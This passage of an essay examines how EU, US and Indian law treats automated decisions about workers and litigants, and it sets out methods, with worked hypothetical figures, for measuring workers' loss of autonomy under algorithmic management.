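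But a directive mostly takes effect through national laws, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had passed theirs by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Unions fear that some governments plan to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

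For now, a courier's rights depend on where she works. If an app suspends her in Tallinn, national law requires a human decision and written reasons. In Berlin, she can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, even though the deadline for implementing it has passed. She can ask a German court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and in some circumstances she could sue the state for losses caused by the delay. Neither option helps much if she needs income within days. Her best option is probably still the GDPR, although it is slow too.

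The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline for implementing a directive to the Court of Justice, which recently fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

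### The EU AI Act

The directive protects people who work through platforms, but not a warehouse worker or office clerk with an ordinary employer. The EU's AI Act covers more workplaces. It classes AI systems as *high-risk* if employers use them to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The Act does not cover all algorithmic management, because a simple rule in a scheduling program may not count as AI.

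The Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps judges research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. Similar tools in arbitration are also high-risk when the outcome has legal effects. This would probably include a European version of the AI arbitrator, even though a human reviews and signs each award. Software that only schedules hearings or anonymises judgments is exempt. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or help police estimate someone's risk of offending are also high-risk.

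Companies that build high-risk systems must test them, document them, keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must tell workers before using such a system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, which addresses a complaint Metikoš made about the 2021 draft.

These provisions offer little help yet because the amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, giving employers more time to comply, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. Until that date, people assessed by these systems must rely on older laws.

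### Courts in the United States and India

American defendants have no equivalent of Article 22. The leading case on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting. The trial judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned, among other reasons, that a commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high-risk.

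Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy, because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described groups of offenders rather than him. The court rejected his appeal because he could see the score and check the answers and records that went into it, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges about its weaknesses, including doubts about how it classifies minority offenders.

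These limits are hard to enforce. In a serious case, a judge can nearly always find other reasons for a long sentence, so an appeal court can't tell whether the score made it longer. The warnings also give the judge no guidance on how far to discount a score that may be biased. Loomis and OQ made similar complaints that a company was hiding how it had scored them, but the American court let the company keep its method secret, while the European rulings require companies to explain their scoring at least in part.

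In the 2026 case *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had left an entire ruling to AI without using any human judgement. He argued that such a ruling wasn't the act of a judge, so her usual immunity from lawsuits didn't apply. A federal judge, Gloria Navarro, disagreed, because deciding a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, Navarro didn't decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would allow it.

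Judicial immunity protects even malicious judges from paying damages, so that losing parties can't sue every judge who rules against them. They can still appeal, but an appeal court normally reviews the ruling, not how the judge wrote it. If the ruling is legally sound, a party who suspects that no human considered the case may have no way to find out.

India's Supreme Court has proposed a much stricter approach. Its draft regulations, published for consultation in June 2026, would let AI help with scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research but ban it from deciding cases or setting sentences. They would also ban risk scores for bail or reoffending and AI assessments of witnesses' credibility, and no authority could relax these bans (rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*). The draft is striking because Indian courts have a backlog of more than 56 million cases.

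The line between using AI for research and using it to decide cases could be hard to enforce. If a judge asks a research tool whether a contract is valid and copies the answer into the judgment, the tool has arguably decided the case. The ban on risk scores would be easier to enforce, because it depends only on whether a court buys such a tool.

### A ban, approval beforehand or an appeal afterwards

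These laws rely on three remedies, which place the burden on different people and catch different mistakes:

| Remedy | Who bears the burden | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning the system | The institution, and people who wait longer for a decision | Every mistake the software would have made | Human mistakes that the software would have avoided |
| Human approval beforehand | The institution, in every case | Mistakes visible in the file, before they do harm | Mistakes in the evidence that the reviewer and the software share |
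| An appeal afterwards | The affected person first, then the institution | Mistakes that the person can recognise and prove | Mistakes that nobody contests, and bad rules behind many decisions |

Institutions have good reason to prefer handling appeals over reviewing every case before acting. Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers' accounts a month for fraud and is wrong about 100 of them. If staff spend fifteen minutes on each flag before acting, the platform pays for 250 hours of work. If it suspends every flagged account immediately, perhaps half of the wrongly flagged drivers and a tenth of the others will appeal. Those 140 appeals take 70 hours at half an hour each.

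Even if staff decide every appeal correctly, 50 honest drivers stay locked out, and the other 50 lose income while they wait. Much of the money the platform saves is a cost it has shifted to these drivers. Human Rights Watch also found mistaken deactivations in Texas, where nearly a third of the platform workers it surveyed said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

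Approval beforehand avoids that loss when the reviewer spots the mistake, but reviewers can also add errors. Neither remedy deals well with a bad rule. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers for missing shifts even when they were ill or on strike. As with Robodebt, one person's successful appeal might have left the rule in place for everyone else. The directive's duty to consult workers' representatives before changing a system could therefore matter as much as the right to a review.

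Platforms object that human approval is too slow as well as too expensive. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform should immediately stop the driver from taking another ride. The directive still requires a human to make that decision. A large platform can keep staff on duty overnight, but a small one may struggle to do so. For a lesser accusation, such as an unnecessary detour, the driver can usually keep working while someone checks. Paying drivers for the time they lose to a mistaken suspension would give platforms a reason to check quickly.

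The trade secrets objection is partly right. Uber argued that revealing details of its fraud checks would help people evade them and competitors copy them. For example, if drivers knew that three cancelled trips in an hour triggered a flag, dishonest drivers would cancel only two. The Amsterdam court accepted that a company may withhold some details, but not that it may refuse to explain anything. A platform can usually tell a driver which trips looked suspicious without revealing the threshold, and an honest driver needs that information most in order to reply.

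Explanation and secrecy conflict when the most useful explanation is how different facts would have changed the result, since that can reveal the threshold. In such cases, the Court of Justice requires the company to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This protects genuine secrets without letting companies alone decide what is secret. But it adds another stage to a process that already takes years, during which a suspended driver has no income from the platform.

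## How to assess a loss of autonomy

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to assess how automated systems affect workers. A regulator, union, court or employer can learn much more about this from existing questionnaires, a comparison group and an audit of individual decisions than from asking workers whether they like the software. Their answers wouldn't show how much control they had lost or whether the software was the cause.

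### What the job allows

The Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ), a general survey about jobs, has three autonomy scales, covering scheduling (such as the order of tasks), methods (how to carry out tasks) and decisions. One of the statements on the decisions scale is "The job allows me to make a lot of decisions on my own." Each scale has three statements, which workers rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a worker's score on the scale is the average of the three ratings.

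Morgeson and Humphrey (2006) tested the Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ) on 540 people in 243 jobs and found it highly reliable, meaning that people answered related statements consistently. Röttgen et al. (2025) used the decision scale with 297 people in Germany who worked in warehouses, made deliveries or did small online tasks for pay. These workers scored 3.28 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.07, which gives an assessor a rough idea of what to expect from similar workers.

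The three scales don't measure *criteria autonomy*, a worker's say over how others judge her work. A call-centre worker may choose her own words but have no say in whether a long call counts against her. *How Algorithmic Direction Affects Work Autonomy Within Varying Control Configurations* (Gensler, Iseke and Abendroth, 2024) studied 559 employees of large German workplaces who received instructions from software every day. Employees tended to keep control over their methods where they also dealt with supervisors or colleagues in person, and where software neither monitored them nor made their skills obsolete. High criteria autonomy also required contact with both supervisors and colleagues, and a chance to learn new skills.

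These patterns come from one point in time, so they don't prove that bringing back a supervisor would restore anyone's autonomy. But they are a good reason to record what else changed when the employer introduced the software. If an employer installed route instructions and removed the team leader in the same month, the instructions may not be the only cause of any loss of autonomy.

### What the software does

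Other questionnaires measure how much of a manager's work the software does. *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire* (Parent-Rocheleau et al., 2024) presents 20 items on monitoring, goal setting, scheduling, performance rating and pay, tested on 1,332 gig workers. Workers who reported more algorithmic management also reported less autonomy. Further analysis suggested that the answers reflected what the systems did, and not just differences between respondents.

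The questionnaire has no scale for dismissal, although *Algorithms as work designers* (Parent-Rocheleau and Parker, 2021) had listed dismissal among six management functions that algorithms can perform. Anyone assessing a delivery app would therefore have to add questions about account deactivation.

Röttgen et al. developed a shorter alternative with 11 items, which workers rate from 1 (not at all) to 5 (yes, exactly). One item in the English version, the *Completeness of Algorithmic Management Questionnaire*, reads "Information technologies (e.g., software, apps) determine which working methods I use." Among 100 German warehouse workers, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.71, so the questionnaires seem to measure much the same thing.

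Neither questionnaire can replace a measure of autonomy. Among the 297 workers, the correlation between algorithmic management and decision autonomy was −0.14, so one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. Algorithmic management was more strongly correlated with a fast pace of work and with irritation. A union that found heavy algorithmic management in a warehouse would know to look for a loss of autonomy there, but it would have to measure that loss separately.

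Software can also help people make their own decisions, for instance by showing a driver where a trip ends before she accepts it. An assessor who asks only about control would miss this support. *Unlocking Perceived Algorithmic Autonomy-Support* introduces a scale that measures whether platform workers feel supported in this way.

### How the work feels

According to *self-determination theory*, a theory of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people need autonomy, competence and good relationships to thrive. Autonomy here means feeling that you have a choice and agree with what you are doing, so it can differ from how much freedom the job allows. A nurse who follows a strict checklist she believes in may score low on the WDQ's methods scale but high on this kind of autonomy. A freelancer who can refuse any job but never dares to may show the opposite pattern.

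In the *Basic Psychological Needs at Work Scale* (Ryan, 2016), workers rate 24 statements about the past four weeks on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements measure whether work satisfies the need for autonomy, for example "I can make the decisions I want about how I do my job." Four others measure whether work frustrates it, for example "My daily activities at work feel like a chain of obligations."

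Frustration is more than a lack of satisfaction. A warehouse picker who can't choose a route may not mind much, but one whom the system forces to hurry past a spill probably will. Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund (2021), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale*, tested a similar questionnaire on 1,432 people in three Norwegian samples and one American one. In every sample, a model that separated satisfaction from frustration fitted the answers better than one that combined them. Frustrated autonomy also correlated with emotional exhaustion, at between 0.40 and 0.59 in the three samples where it was measured, although exhausted people may be quicker to feel pressured.

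Employers have their own reasons to care about these scores. *Understanding and shaping the future of work with self-determination theory* (Gagné, Parker and colleagues, 2022) cites combined evidence from many studies that people whose needs are met perform better, burn out less and are less likely to want to quit.

Ryan's instructions promise workers that their supervisor will never know how they answered. Workers may not believe this if their employer already tracks every scan. An outside body should therefore collect the answers and publish no averages for very small groups.

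### People who get used to less freedom

All these questionnaires can mislead when people adapt to having less autonomy. Philosophers call it an *adaptive preference* when people come to want only what they can get. After two years of following instructions, a picker may forget that she used to plan her own route, and rate her job's autonomy 4 when she would once have rated it 2. A survey could then show autonomy recovering although the job had not changed.

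One way to detect a change in workers' standards is to have them rate the same fictional job whenever they rate their own. Suppose they read about a warehouse picker who chooses when to take breaks but not which route to walk, and rate her autonomy at 2.5 before the system arrives and 2.8 a year later. Since the fictional job is the same, their standards are probably lower, and their later ratings of their own jobs may be about 0.3 points too high.

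Questions about behaviour also help. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) suggests observable signs of autonomy, including whether workers can depart from what the software recommends. A warehouse could count how often pickers leave the suggested route. If they leave it on only 3% of trips, the routes may be excellent, or the pickers may be afraid of a warning. To find out, the employer could suspend the warnings for a fortnight. If the figure then jumps to 20%, fear probably explained much of the low figure.

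### Six steps

An assessment can follow these steps:

1. Name the people whose autonomy is at stake. Software that saves a manager time may take decisions away from her staff.
2. Choose a realistic baseline, which means the manager or judge whom people would otherwise face, with an ordinary workload and ordinary faults.
3. Measure work autonomy, standing and domination separately.
4. Compare any change with the change in a similar group that doesn't use the system.
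5. Check who loses most.
6. Weigh the gains against the losses, without letting one person's gain cancel another person's rights.

The choice of baseline can determine the result before anyone collects data. A union might compare the software with a patient supervisor who knows everybody's circumstances, while a vendor might compare it with a bullying one. The employer's records and interviews with staff should show how the previous supervisors actually behaved. If they already dictated every route, the software has taken away little work autonomy, even if it looks controlling.

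An assessor should report both how people's standing has changed and whether it is now good enough. If warnings never came with reasons under either the old supervisors or the new software, the software hasn't reduced anyone's standing, but workers are still owed those reasons.

### A warehouse before and after

Suppose a company installs software in a warehouse to tell workers what to do next and how, and to issue automatic warnings to those who fall behind. Another of its warehouses does similar work and won't get the software until next year. In each warehouse, 150 workers complete the nine WDQ autonomy statements just before the software arrives and again six months later:

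| Average autonomy (1 to 5) | Before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with the system | 3.6 | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| Warehouse without it | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |

Autonomy also fell slightly in the warehouse without the software, perhaps because the second survey came in a busier season. Subtracting that drop from the drop in the other warehouse leaves a loss of 0.6 points. Researchers call this comparison *difference in differences*. It assumes that autonomy in the two warehouses would have changed by the same amount without the software. This is more plausible if their scores rose and fell together in earlier surveys.

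A loss of 0.6 points equals answering one step lower on five or six of the nine statements. If the standard deviation is 0.9, the loss is 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of a worker's colleagues used to have more autonomy than she has now, assuming hers was average before the loss. This is a large effect, more than twice the adjusted gap in the European survey for workers under all four kinds of monitoring and algorithmic management. With the standard deviation of 1.07 that Röttgen et al. found, the same loss would be 0.56 standard deviations, so an assessor should always report the loss in points as well.

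The result also needs a margin of error. If individual workers' changes have a standard deviation of 0.9 too, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.9²/150 + 0.9²/150) ≈ 0.2

so the loss is probably between 0.4 and 0.8 points. This margin covers only the chance differences between workers. It doesn't cover the possibility that the first warehouse also got a harsh new site manager that spring, which would affect all 150 workers at once. Surveying more people in the same two warehouses wouldn't solve that problem. A company with twenty warehouses could solve most of it by drawing lots to decide which ones get the software first.

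People who quit are easy to miss. Suppose one worker in ten left the first warehouse because of the software and would have rated their autonomy at 1.9. Including them would lower the second average from 2.9 to 2.8. The assessor should try to survey people who left, and should compare each remaining worker's answers with their earlier ones.

The overall average also doesn't show which kinds of autonomy workers lost. Suppose that, after subtracting the changes in the other warehouse, the loss is 0.1 points for scheduling, 0.6 for decisions and 1.1 for methods. Workers have kept nearly all their influence over their timetable but lost much of their control over how they do the job, so a better rota app would not address the main loss.

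The workers also don't all lose the same amount of autonomy. If the 100 pickers lose 0.8 points each on average and the 50 packers lose 0.2, the overall average loss is still 0.6, but most of it is among the pickers. The assessor should choose which groups to compare in advance, because comparing thirty groups will probably turn up a large difference by chance. Some groups are also too small for a useful average. If only six pickers have a disability, it makes more sense to interview them about whether the route instructions allow for their disabilities.

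### An audit of the warnings

A worker with little choice of route may still have good standing if she can get a wrongful warning removed. Suppose the software issues 1,000 warnings in its first year, workers appeal 80 of them, and the company reverses 32.

The company might point out that it reversed only 3.2% of warnings, and the union might reply that 40% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure shows how many warnings were wrong, because most workers never appealed and those who did probably had better cases than average.

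An audit can provide that figure. The assessor draws 200 of the 1,000 warnings at random, appealed or not, and has reviewers examine the original evidence without knowing how any appeal ended. The reviewers should also speak to each worker, since the data may not show a blocked aisle. If they find 24 wrong warnings, the error rate is 12%, which suggests about 120 wrong warnings in all. If all 32 reversals were justified, appeals corrected roughly a quarter of these, and about 88 undeserved warnings still stand.

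A different random sample would have given a somewhat different answer. The audit covered a fifth of the warnings, so the uncertainty comes from the other four-fifths, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200 × 0.8) ≈ 0.04

The error rate is therefore probably between 8% and 16%, or 80 to 160 wrong warnings. Appeals corrected between 20% and 40% of these, so most of the mistakes remained.

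The assessor could then examine the 48 appeals that the company rejected. Suppose eight of these also concerned wrong warnings. That would mean workers had appealed against 40 of the estimated 120 wrong warnings, and the company had corrected 32. The people deciding appeals were doing a fairly good job, but two-thirds of the wrong warnings never reached them. The company should therefore find out why people don't appeal before it spends money on a better appeal panel. Perhaps the form takes an hour, or workers think they will lose shifts if they complain.

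The assessor should also compare the software's errors with those the supervisors made before it. Suppose the supervisors used to issue 300 warnings a year, and an audit of their old files finds that 15%, or 45 a year, were wrong. The software is slightly more accurate, but it issues so many more warnings that about 120 a year are wrong. The company can reply that it also catches many more real failures. That may be true, but the assessor should check how serious those failures are, since a sensible supervisor might have ignored a delay of two minutes.

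A count of errors also can't show whether workers received reasons they could use. For the same 200 warnings, the assessor can check whether each worker learned what the system had recorded, whether that record triggered the warning, and how long any correction took. Delay matters because removing a warning does little for a worker if the company has already denied her a promotion.

### Powers the employer hasn't used

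To detect domination, an assessor has to read the contracts and the software's settings, and find out what the employer could do tomorrow and who could stop it. Questionnaires and appeal records don't reliably reveal domination, because the employer may never have used its power.

Suppose the warehouse manager can raise everyone's pace by changing one number on a screen. The contract doesn't require notice, three automatic warnings are enough for dismissal, and the nearest similar job is an hour away. Even if the manager has never raised the pace, the workers are probably more dominated than before, because supervisors used to have to persuade or threaten people one at a time to make them work faster.

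A list of powers, each with the check on it, is more useful than a score out of five, which would be misleading. The assessor should also test the checks, since a company handbook may describe a consultation committee that hasn't met for three years. If the committee does meet, the assessor can find out whether management went ahead with the last change it opposed.

### Weighing the gains

The software might bring benefits. Suppose pickers walk two kilometres less per shift, injuries have fallen, and favourites no longer get the easiest work. Many pickers may think these benefits are worth losing control of their route, and they are entitled to make that trade. The best way to find out whether they think so is to offer a real alternative, such as letting them switch off the route instructions for a month, and see how many choose it.

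The wrongful warnings are different, because shorter walks for everyone don't compensate the 88 people who could lose their jobs over a mistake. A majority of the staff also can't fairly vote away those people's right to a hearing. No employer can avoid every mistake, but the company needs a reasonable way of correcting them, and has to pay for it out of the savings from the software.

These figures would give a regulator good grounds to stop the company from dismissing people based on automatic warnings until a second audit gives better results. The company could send each worker the evidence with the warning and give her a way to contest it on her scanner that takes only a minute. A person could also check warnings before they take effect, though this helps only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. Meanwhile, the union could negotiate a cap on the pace and more freedom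 over the route, since these are matters for bargaining rather than a ban.

### A court tool

A tool that drafts judgments affects at least two people, the judge and the litigant, and it may help one while harming the other. The WDQ's decision scale suits the judge reasonably well but makes no sense for the litigant, who doesn't work at the court and mainly needs to know whether the judge considered her arguments.

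Suppose a court randomly assigns 400 small claims, half to judges with the tool and half to judges without it. Judges who use it rate their own autonomy slightly higher, because it saves them routine drafting and they can change whatever they like. Lawyers who don't know which cases used the tool then read the files and the judgments. They find that the judgment answers the losing side's main argument in 150 of the 200 cases with the tool (75%) and 170 of the 200 without it (85%). The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The tool therefore probably makes losing parties less likely to get an answer, even though the judges who use it feel freer.

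Requiring judges to give written reasons when they override a risk score takes away some of their freedom, but defendants may gain if this restrains a magistrate who detains nearly everyone. Judges' freedom matters here mostly because it lets them respond to the person in court and resist pressure from the government. If the magistrate was not using that freedom for either purpose, losing it is a weak objection to the score.

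The assessor should compare either tool with the hearing that people now get, which might last five minutes, with no lawyer present. To check for domination, the assessor should find out who can change the tool's settings. It is a serious problem if a ministry that is often a party in the court's cases can quietly make the tool stricter, even if every judgment so far has been sound.

### Is autonomy something a number can measure?

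A worker might object that scoring her autonomy at 2.9 repeats the software's mistake of reducing her to a pick rate. Konjen argues that performance measures miss work such as mentoring, and an autonomy score could have similar gaps. Choosing which box to fetch first and choosing when to go to the toilet are different kinds of freedom, even if each changes the score by half a point.

This objection is right that an average score of 2.9 doesn't show which of the lost choices mattered to people or why, so the assessor also needs interviews. If a picker says that planning her own route was the only interesting part of the job, that may matter more than the size of the drop. A company could also manipulate the score by letting workers choose the colour of their scanner and the music in the canteen. Some would then agree more strongly that their job lets them make a lot of decisions.

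Despite this objection, the company still has a reason to measure the loss of autonomy. It already measures speed, cost and errors to the second decimal place, and managers will find it easy to ignore a loss that appears only in a few anecdotes. The comparison between the two warehouses requires only that workers who lose control over their work tend to give lower ratings, which is much easier to defend than the claim that autonomy is a number.

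A single index that combined work autonomy, standing and domination would be harder to defend, because the company could offset the uncorrected warnings in its total score by giving everyone a more flexible rota.
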